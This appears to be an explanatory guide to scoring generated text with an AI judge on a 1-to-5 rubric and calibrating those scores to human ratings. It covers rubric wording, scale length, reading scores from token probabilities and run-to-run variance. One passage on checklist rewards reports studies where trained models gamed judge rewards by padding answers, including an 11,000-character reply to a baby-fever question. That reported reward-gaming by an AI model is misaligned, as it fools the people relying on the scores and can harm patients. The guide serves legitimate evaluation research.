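# Scoring generated text with one AI judge on a 1-to-5 rubric, and calibrating the scores to human ratings

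## What a judge score measures and what calibration changes

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM), the judge, grades another model's output, such as a summary, a chatbot's reply or a clinical note. The judge receives the output and a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, and returns a score, very often a whole number from 1 to 5. LLM judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human raters. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantiles, Not Points* that human rating is slow, that raters need recruiting and training, and that the cost grows with every new model, prompt or use case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 healthcare studies from 2024 that used such judges, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

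AI judges often rank outputs in roughly the order that people would, but give scores that are higher or lower overall. For example, a judge may give 2s where experts give 4s. Calibration corrects this difference without changing the judge. Human experts rate some of the outputs that the judge has scored, and an analyst works out how the two sets of scores relate. The analyst can then convert each new judge score into an estimate of the rating a person would have given.

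In 2023, three projects made it common to prompt a model for a score on a 1-to-5 or 1-to-10 scale. G-Eval supplied prompts with a separate rubric for each quality of a summary, such as coherence or fluency, and weighted the possible scores by their probabilities. MT-Bench used AI judges to score chatbot conversations. Its creators reported that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, a figure that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) still cites. Prometheus was a model trained specifically to grade. The models behind all three projects are long out of date, but the scoring format is still in use.

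### The rubric and the human reference

A score means little without its rubric, and rubrics differ a lot in how precisely they define each score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a prompt that listed helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider when giving a rating from 0 to 100, but did not explain how a 60 differs from a 70. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) used a nine-point scale for workplace tasks with level descriptions, which explain what a given score means. A 1 meant that the response needed complete rework, a 7 that it was just sufficient without edits, and a 9 that it was of superior quality. Two people can use these descriptions to argue about whether a particular 7 is right, which is much harder to do for a 70 on the 0-to-100 scale.

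The human reference is the rating that the judge's score is compared with. It can be one person's score, or the mean or consensus of several people's scores, and it need not be the truth about the output. Lyu and Thompson measured agreement with workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation, without assuming that the workers were correct. The choice of people can greatly change the measured agreement. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). The crowdworkers' aggregate ratings were reliable, not just noise, and the expert panel predicted them no better than the judge did. The two panels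 seem to have been rating different things. A description of a judge as "calibrated to human ratings" is therefore incomplete unless it says who the raters were.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

A judge can also be shown two outputs for the same task and asked to pick the better one. This method, called pairwise comparison, is usually better than scoring at telling outputs apart. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both methods on 403 pairs of responses, where one response used what the system knew about the user appropriately and the other did not. When five judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. It scored lower in only about 1%, so nearly all the failures were ties. When the judges saw both responses together, they picked the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

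Scores also tend to bunch together. In the scientific domains of *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, 95% to 98% of rubric scores were 4.0 or higher, and all the models' averages were within one point of each other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how reliably one judge could tell 12 systems apart given unlimited test items. The maximum reliability was 0.986 out of 1 for pairwise comparison, if each pair appeared in both orders, and between 0.600 and 0.798 for rubric scores.

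However, forcing a judge to choose between two responses produces a winner even when they are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored paired responses on a ten-point scale. The average difference between paired responses was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, with no statistically significant difference overall. The same judges still picked winners when asked to compare the responses, and on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next.

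The more basic limitation is that a comparison doesn't show whether either output is good. Statistical models such as Bradley–Terry convert a record of wins and losses into a strength for each competitor, but adding 10 to every strength leaves the predicted wins unchanged. As Lyu and Thompson note, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so these strengths alone cannot give the share of outputs that a professional would accept. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists other uses that need an absolute score: grading against a rubric, feedback to students, and reward modelling, where the scores are used to train another model. Someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better should probably compare them directly. A 1-to-5 score is useful when the absolute level of quality matters, so it has to measure that level accurately.

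### What kind of number a 3 is

A Likert scale is the sum or average of a person's ratings of several statements about one subject, though people often use the term for any 1-to-5 rating. The social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the technique in 1932, with options for each statement running from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". A single statement with its options is a Likert item. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers on computer-generated text and found 37 that used Likert scales, only one of which combined the items as Likert intended. A judge's score for coherence is one rating, so it is at most a Likert item.

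A single rating is ordinal, which means that the numbers give only an order, and this affects the arithmetic. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, give the example of a fluency scale, where nothing guarantees that "very disfluent" is as far from "disfluent" as "slightly disfluent" is from "slightly fluent". They picture quality as a continuous line that the rater cuts at a series of thresholds into segments of any width, one for each rating.

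Averaging scores assumes that the steps between levels are equally wide. Suppose system A's three outputs get 3, 3 and 3, while system B's get 2, 2 and 4. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. If the five levels are relabelled 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, which keeps their order and only widens the step from 3 to 4, B's mean rises to 3.33 and A's stays at 3, so B is ahead. The medians are 3 for A and 2 for B under both labellings. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) judged whether a statistic suits a scale by whether the conclusion stays the same under every relabelling the scale permits.

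Stevens nevertheless saw no good purpose in banning means of ordinal data. He wrote that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that they often lead to useful results. That seems about right, though it leaves whoever computes the mean to justify treating the steps as equal. In the review by Amidei and colleagues, only three of the 68 papers that treated their ratings as equally spaced justified doing so. The assumption matters mostly when differences between systems are small. In simulations by Howcroft and Rieser, a statistical model that treated the ratings as ordinal detected true differences between systems about as often with 50 items as an equal-steps model did with 100.

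Calibrating with a flexible mapping removes the need to assume that the steps between the judge's scores are equal, because the mapping can stretch the step from 2 to 3 and shrink the step from 4 to 5. But an analyst who averages several people's ratings into a reference, or reports a system's mean human score, still assumes that the steps between human ratings are equal.

### Same order, different level

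Lyu and Thompson open their audit of 33 judge configurations with an invented example of what can go wrong. A worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries on the nine-point scale, where 7 is the pass mark, and an AI judge rates the same five.

| Summary | Worker's score | Judge's score | Worker's verdict | Verdict from the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | fail | fail |
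| B | 6 | 2 | fail | fail |
| C | 7 | 3 | pass | fail |
| D | 8 | 4 | pass | fail |
| E | 9 | 5 | pass | fail |

Rank agreement is how closely the judge and humans match in the order they give outputs. Here it is perfect, because the worker and the judge order all ten pairs of the five summaries identically. Level agreement is how closely their scores match in value, and here it is very poor. The judge's average is 3 and the worker's is 7, a mean bias of −4. The worker would use three of the five summaries as they stand, but none is usable according to the judge's scores.

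The ordinary (Pearson) correlation would not expose the problem either, since it also equals 1 in this example. Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant can change the average to any value, but it leaves both the rank and Pearson correlations the same. A high correlation with human ratings is therefore no evidence about pass rates or average quality, though people often present it as the main reason to trust a judge.

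Milder versions appear in real data. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges tended to give high scores on the same metrics as humans did, even where the scores differed. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared decompiled code, which is source code that a program reconstructs from finished software, before and after a language model tidied it. A human rater and a judge both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, and their rank correlation was 0.77, but the gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Almost all of the disagreement concerned the untidied code. Adding a constant to the judge's scores would not fix this, because the two scales differ in spread as well as level. It is also unclear whether the judge was at fault, because the study had only one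 human rater, who gave exactly the same score only a quarter of the time when rating four of the pairs again.

### What a calibration map changes

A calibration map is a function g that takes the judge's raw score j and returns a calibrated score g(j), which estimates the human rating. For the five summaries, g(j) = j + 4 reproduces the worker's ratings exactly. Real data don't fit a formula this exactly, so the analyst has to fit g to a sample of outputs that have both a judge score and a human rating, then test it on outputs not used in the fitting.

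Most calibration maps in use are monotone, meaning a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated one. Such a map cannot reverse the order of two outputs, although it can give them the same score. Subasic and colleagues tried 17 calibration methods with four judges on five datasets, all with five-point scales. Fourteen of the methods brought scores significantly closer to the human ratings, but the median rank correlation with those ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. If a judge orders outputs badly, calibration can bring its scores closer to human ratings but will not fix the order.

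Improving how the judge ranks texts requires changing the judge or its instructions. Rewriting the prompt, for instance by adding a sentence about what deserves a 5, changes the task and therefore the raw scores. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by training it on human judgements. It can bring a judge closer to human raters, but Subasic and colleagues point out that it requires a new training run whenever the rubric, the subject area or the underlying model changes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that fine-tuning is often impractical or impossible for teams that can reach the judge only through a company's programming interface. A calibration map needs no access to the model's internals, but it applies only to the prompt and model it was fitted to.

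In machine learning, "calibration" also commonly refers to confidence. A judge is calibrated in this sense if it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this and four related measures to 14 models. A judge could pass such a test on pairwise choices without giving any 1-to-5 scores, and a judge with accurate confidence could still score two points below an expert. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats confidence and agreement with humans as separate measurement problems. The two kinds of calibration share a name partly because both can fit a curve to a model's raw numbers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* compares its correction of judge scores to Platt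 scaling, a standard method that uses logistic regression to turn a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

Some authors use "calibration" even more loosely. Li and colleagues recorded it in 8 of their 134 healthcare studies, and they included precautions such as showing two answers in both orders or checking whether a judge favours longer ones. Those precautions can make a judge more consistent without using any human ratings.

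## Writing the rubric and choosing the scale

A team should finalize its rubric before collecting human ratings or fitting a calibration map. Human raters and the judge both use the rubric to score, and the map is valid only for the wording it was fitted to.

### One quality per criterion

A criterion such as "overall quality" leaves each rater to decide how much accuracy, completeness and style should count, so two raters who agree about all three can still give different scores. Naming a single quality, such as factual accuracy, removes this source of disagreement.

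A rubric with a separate score for each quality doesn't guarantee that the judge will keep the qualities apart. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece of work affects the scores for its separate qualities. For example, a summary might get a high accuracy score because it is fluent. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, which required a separate call to the model for each criterion.

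Scoring each criterion in a separate call may also let each one keep its full description. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), detailed guidelines worked better than short keywords when the judge gave an essay one overall score, but keywords usually worked better when it scored several traits at once. The strongest judge in that comparison was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and newer models may handle long prompts better.

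Scoring each quality separately also shows where a judge is weak. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, had GPT-4o rate what surgeons said to trainees during operations on six criteria, each from 1 to 5. They compared its scores with the average of two human raters' scores using weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more. Kappa was 0.79 for whether the feedback was actionable and 0.54 for whether it was timely. The two humans also agreed least with each other on timeliness, at 0.44. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 pieces of feedback, but a single quality score would have hidden the difference.

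### Describing the levels

A level description should refer to things a rater can point to in the output. For example, a rater can check "one wrong detail, but the main event is right" against the text, whereas "good accuracy" only restates the score.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the effect of describing each score in the prompt. Their full prompt contained the criteria, a description of each score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that deserved a 5. They removed parts of this prompt and recorded how well the judge's scores correlated with human ratings.

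| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered the correlation more than removing the reference answer did, and the weaker judge was affected more. In a further test, describing only scores 1 and 5 surprisingly worked as well as describing all five. That is some reason to keep the judge's prompt short, but correlation doesn't show whether the judge's 3 means the same as a person's 3. The descriptions of scores 2 to 4 are probably more important for the human raters, because a calibration map can correct a judge that gives 3s too readily but can't correct for raters who each have their own idea of a 3.

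Newer models seem to need less instruction to score simple qualities. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models with prompts ranging from a bare instruction to a long one that described the levels. They measured agreement with human ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was about 0.96 for sentence sentiment with every prompt. For toxicity, which people also agreed on less, it rose from 0.910 to 0.941, but much of that gain came from correcting a confusing scale.

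More detail can also make a judge stricter. In a second task, the same models checked answers to difficult exam questions against the known solutions. Wrong answers that they accepted made up 81.3% of their mistakes with the bare prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one, while overall accuracy hardly changed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that judges with detailed instructions gave more consistent scores when the wording around those instructions varied.

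### Reference answers, examples and reasons

A reference answer helps most when a task has more or less one right answer. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) gave their judge an expert's solution to each German law problem, and the judge's scores correlated with human grades at 0.76. However, a judge may mark down a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference. For a summary, the source document serves as the reference, and a judge can't assess accuracy without it. Human raters should see the same reference material as the judge, since otherwise the two are doing different tasks.

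Scored examples show the judge what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose examples that their human raters had agreed on and whose average ratings were close to a point on the scale. There is little evidence that examples help. Adding three examples and slightly fuller instructions raised alpha for toxicity only from 0.910 to 0.916. The longest prompt did better, but it added level descriptions, a reasoning procedure and more examples together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Any output used as an example in the prompt has to be left out of the calibration and held-out sets, because the prompt gives the judge its score.

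The output format should let a program find the score reliably. Nagl and colleagues required a fixed JSON structure, asked the judge again if its reply didn't fit, and reported a failure if the reply still couldn't be read. Recording the failures is worthwhile because the outputs that break the format may be unusual in other ways, and dropping them silently could bias the results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff review earlier work that found strict formats can harm open-ended reasoning but have no effect on classification or slightly improve it. Choosing one of five scores is closer to classification than to open-ended reasoning.

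The last choice is whether the judge should explain its score before giving it. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full rubric and a reference answer, explaining first made almost no difference to the correlation with humans (0.666 against 0.664). With neither in the prompt, it raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. An explanation therefore seems to improve the scores much less when the judge has a good rubric. Asking for one can still be worth the extra tokens, because a person can read it to see why an output got a 2.

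### A complete rubric beside a vague one

The following rubric, invented for illustration, puts these choices together for the factual accuracy of a summary.

```
Criterion: factual accuracy.
Judge only whether the document supports what the summary states.
Ignore style, length and anything the summary leaves out.

An error is a statement that the document contradicts or does not support, even if the statement is true. A major error, such as the wrong outcome of a vote, gives the reader a wrong idea of the main event or finding. Any other error, such as the wrong day of the week, is minor.

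A text with no errors scores 5. A text with only minor errors scores 4 if it has one minor error and 3 if it has two or more. A text with major errors scores 2 if it has one major error and 1 if it has two or more, regardless of any minor errors.

List the errors first, then choose the score. Return only this JSON:
{"errors": [{"statement": "...",
             "document_says": "...",
             "severity": "minor or major"}],
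 "score": <whole number from 1 to 5>}
```

A vague rubric might read, "Rate the factual accuracy of the summary from 1 to 5, where 1 is poor, 3 is average and 5 is excellent." The document being summarized might be a short news item: "On Tuesday the town council voted 7 to 4 to close the Elm Street library in June. Its twelve staff will move to the central branch."

| Summary | Score under the full rubric | What the vague rubric leaves undecided |
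|---|---|---|
| "The council voted to close the library, which opened in 1931." (True, but not in the document.) | 4 | Whether a true statement from elsewhere is an error |
| "On Wednesday the council voted to close the library, which has ten staff." | 3 | Whether two wrong details are average or poor |
| "On Tuesday the council voted 7 to 4 against closing the Elm Street library." | 2 | Whether one serious mistake outweighs several correct details |
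| "The council held a vote about a library." | 5 | Whether to mark down a summary for saying very little |

Raters using the vague version could reasonably disagree about all four summaries, and a judge could resolve each ambiguity in its own way. The full rubric has weaknesses too. It gives the nearly empty summary a 5, so completeness needs a separate criterion. It counts errors, which gives long summaries more chances to lose points, so it suits summaries of similar length. Raters still have to decide which errors are major, and most of their remaining disagreements will probably be about that.

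### How many points the scale should have

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The students used the different scales in sessions about a week or more apart, so that they would not just remember their earlier scores. The researchers then compared each item's average human score with its average model score, using the intraclass correlation. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and unlike an ordinary correlation, the value falls when one group consistently scores higher than the other.

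| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

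The 0-to-5 scale gave the best overall agreement with human ratings, slightly ahead of 0 to 100, and 0 to 10 gave the worst. The two exceptions among the benchmarks were sentence similarity, which did best on 0 to 100, and chatbot answers, which did best on 0 to 10. The best scale also varied by model. GPT-4o agreed with people most closely on 0 to 5 (0.816), and the small Mistral 7B on 0 to 100 (0.643). The choice of task affected agreement far more than the choice of scale.

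The study is limited evidence for a 1-to-5 rubric because it didn't test that scale. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale, so the study compared the scales' ranges more than their number of levels. Most of the prompts didn't describe the levels, and the one for chatbot answers had only bands labelled from "poor" to "excellent", much like the vague rubric above.

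Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, by contrast, lean toward finer scales. After conversion to a common 1-to-7 scale, judge scores on the finer scales (0 to 1 in decimals, and 0 to 100) differed from the human average by 0.44 points per item, compared with 0.55 for the coarser ones. Part of this advantage probably arises because the human reference was an average of at least ten ratings, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't exactly match an average such as 4.4. A scale from −3 to 3 had a larger effect, with judges overrating toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The researchers suspect that the judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint.

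Neither study gives strong evidence against a 1-to-5 scale. Its main advantage is that a team can write five distinct level descriptions that people can remember, which it could hardly do for 101 levels. A team that changes scales later will need a new calibration map, because halving a judge's 0-to-10 scores will not reproduce the scores it would have given out of 5. When Li and colleagues compared each model's scores across the three scales, the average intraclass correlation was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for chatbot answers.

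### Testing whether the judge applies the rubric

A judge's scores may look plausible even if they depend too little on the output being scored. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for signs of this in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with yes/no criteria written by physicians. A judge decided whether answers from four models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion's text, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where chance is 0.50. Its plain accuracy was sometimes lower than it would have been if the classifier had always guessed the more common verdict.

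This result alone doesn't show that the judge was at fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Answers will usually fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose, whoever is judging. The researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and in 17.8% it had them the wrong way round. In the second, they kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

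These figures are poor, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model, and another small model wrote the test answers and the reversed criteria. An answer may also have failed some criteria even after they were reversed, in which case the judge was right to keep its verdict. A current frontier model would very likely do better. Any team could repeat the tests with little effort.

For the summary rubric above, someone could take a summary that scored 5, reverse the outcome of the vote and check that the score falls to 2. They could also improve the style without changing the facts and check that the score stays the same. The classifier test is mainly useful when each task has its own criteria. If every output is scored with the same rubric, the rubric's text can't predict which outputs will score well, although it can still raise or lower all the scores.

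With yes/no criteria, a team can also look for the individual lines that cause errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with known correct ones. The judge marked as present 10.4% of the elements that were missing from answers, and marked as missing 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so those five would be the obvious ones to rewrite first. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) measured agreement between people and models on each item of a checklist for appraising research, revised the items and measured again.

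### A rating or a list of yes/no criteria

A team can ask a series of yes/no questions and add up the points instead of asking for a score from 1 to 5. The main argument for this is that people and judges agree more easily on simple questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tested models on designing software specifications, a judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of yes/no criteria, and two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reported that agreement between judges and humans rose by about 20 percentage points when it replaced three-level grades with yes/no ones. Some of that rise is expected because two options leave fewer ways to disagree than three.

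*EuroExec* (2026) compared checklists and ratings directly and found a smaller advantage for checklists. Experts assessed answers to business questions with both a rubric score and a checklist from the question's author. Agreement between different experts' rankings was 0.43 for the checklist and 0.35 for the rubric score. Neither figure is high, since 1 would mean identical order. Checklists can also be more informative, because they show which criteria a low-scoring answer failed.

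The argument for a single overall rating is that adding up scores on separate criteria often fails to capture quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that two answers can satisfy quite different criteria and receive the same total. An answer can miss the one criterion that matters and make up the points on unimportant ones.

The clearest evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for answers that score well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using the weighted sum of yes/no criteria as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer made the right decision for the patient. When a user wrote "My baby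 has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed only the way the criteria were combined. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earned points only if it met every one in the group, recovered about a third of the loss.

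In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for a single rating, as long as the judge could see a checklist. They trained a model with several kinds of reward and tested each version on HealthBench. The model scored 23.9% when the reward was a bare 1-to-10 rating, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge gave one overall rating with a task-specific checklist in view. Across their experiments, giving one overall rating with a checklist also worked better than adding up item scores from the same kind of checklist. Showing the judge the checklist's content seems to have helped more than adding up the item scores did.

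However, using a single rating does not prevent a model from learning to please the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward, a single rating from a judge that sees a checklist, and changed only the judge. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 after it, depending on the judge. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from about 4% before training. Yes/no criteria don't always lead to padding, either. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on about seven expert-written criteria per prompt improved its score from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. The biggest gains were in style and format, and some of the factual criteria stayed unmet.

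Training is far more likely than ordinary evaluation to expose a rubric's weaknesses, because the model has thousands of chances to find them. In both settings, though, points for minor successes can offset a serious failure. A reasonable compromise is to have the judge answer specific questions and then give a rating under rules that prevent this. In the summary rubric above, the judge lists the errors, and a summary with a major error scores at most 2, however many details are correct. Totals from checklists that differ from task to task are also harder to calibrate, because 60% of an easy list and 60% of a hard one represent different levels of quality.

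### Drafting criteria automatically

Writing good criteria takes expert time, so researchers have tried to hand some of the work to language models. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method called AutoCalibrate. A language model is given several small samples from a set of expert-scored outputs and drafts criteria that would explain the scores. The method then tries each draft as a judge prompt, keeps those whose scores correlate best with the experts', and prompts the model to revise them using examples where the judge's scores differed from the experts'.

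In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, scores given under the revised criteria correlated significantly better with expert ratings on several datasets. The method rewrites the judge's prompt but doesn't fit a calibration map. Because it chooses criteria by correlation, the judge could still be too harsh or too generous. A team using such a method would still need to fit and test a map on human ratings not used to choose the criteria.

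Later methods need fewer human scores. Kocielnik and colleagues ran GPT-4o several separate times to propose criteria for surgical feedback, then merged those that produced similar scores, leaving the six criteria described earlier. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, generated yes/no criteria for about 110,000 questions. They combined drafts from different models, then made the criteria more demanding because nearly every competent answer scored high on general ones. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles an unusual input.

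Models draft better criteria when they have something reliable to work from, such as reference answers. In the HealthBench experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, training with criteria that a model drafted from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for criteria written by people and 32.0% for criteria drafted by a model without reference answers.

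## Turning the judge's output into one score

A judge's reply may contain paragraphs of reasoning, a separate score for each criterion, or a refusal to score, and the same prompt can produce a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. An analyst therefore needs a rule for turning the reply into one raw score per output. The rule has to stay the same after calibration, because a mapping to human ratings that was fitted to one kind of raw score may be wrong for another.

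### Three ways to read a score

The simplest rule is to take the whole number that the judge writes. This works with any model, but it discards information. A language model writes text in units called tokens, and before writing each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. When a setting called temperature is 0, the model picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make its choice more random.

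The second rule uses the probabilities of the five score tokens. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, multiplied each possible score by its probability and added up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.08, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20. The weighted score is 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.75 + 1.80 + 1.00 = 3.73, while the most likely score is 4. For another output, the probabilities might be 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.50 and 0.40. The most likely score is still 4, but the weighted score is 4.28.

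The third rule is to run the judge several times at a temperature above 0 and average the scores. If the judge writes only the score and the temperature is 1, this average approaches the probability-weighted score as the number of runs grows. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 runs.

G-Eval used weighting because judges tended to give most outputs the same digit, often a 3, and wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. On SummEval, weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

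Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most likely judgement with the mean of its possible judgements, weighted by their probabilities. They used pairs of responses where people had preferred one, and measured how often the judge favoured the same response, counting a tie as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without explaining itself, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. These judges are now old, and the test covered only which response scored higher, so it doesn't show that a weighted 3.73 is closer than a 4 to the score a person would give.

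### Token probabilities and reasoning

The weighted score requires access to token probabilities. Researchers can read all of them when they run the model on their own hardware. Narayanan did this without having the judge write anything, reading the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 at the point where the answer would begin and rescaling them to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the digits' combined probability was always at least 0.9997. This figure is worth checking because if it were only 0.6, the model might have been about to refuse or write a sentence, and rescaling would hide that.

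Companies that host models may reveal only some token probabilities. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a digit was not among them, the researchers gave it a probability of 0.00001, which is too small to affect a weighted mean noticeably.

A judge that reasons before scoring causes two further problems. One is finding the score in the output, since the reasoning may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". In the same study, a program looked for the label "Score:" and took the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. The researchers checked 300 outputs by hand and found no mistakes.

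The other problem is that the reasoning usually settles the score before the judge writes it. If the judge concludes its reasoning by noting one minor error in the summary, the next digit is almost certain to be a 4. Wang and colleagues found that, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The weighted score after reasoning is therefore often close to a whole number, and it reflects the judge's uncertainty given only that one line of reasoning. The judge might reason differently on another run and end with a confident 3, so an analyst has to run it more than once to see that kind of uncertainty.

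Turning reasoning off just to get a wider spread of probabilities is probably a mistake with current models. Wang and colleagues found that judges usually scored better without it, but they tested brief explanations from models not built to reason. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) found that a low level of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters from a kappa of 0.701 to 0.760. It lowered agreement for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, from 0.750 to 0.700, so the setting needs testing on each judge.

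### How much scores change between runs

A judge's scores for the same response vary much more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at the lowest temperature to 1.01 at the highest. Ranking the responses by their average score worked equally well at all three temperatures.

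Analysts can't always choose a low temperature. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of grading programming homework, could set GPT-4.1's temperature to 0, but the GPT-5 models it used required at least 1. When GPT-5 mini graded the same 23 students' work five times, one student's total varied by 6.5 points.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores either. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly mark 60 essays, each out of 20, at that setting, and only about 10% of the essays got the same mark in every run. Its marks for structured questions hardly changed. Some models are also more consistent than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three frontier models grade Thai bar exam answers at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of the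 same model was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

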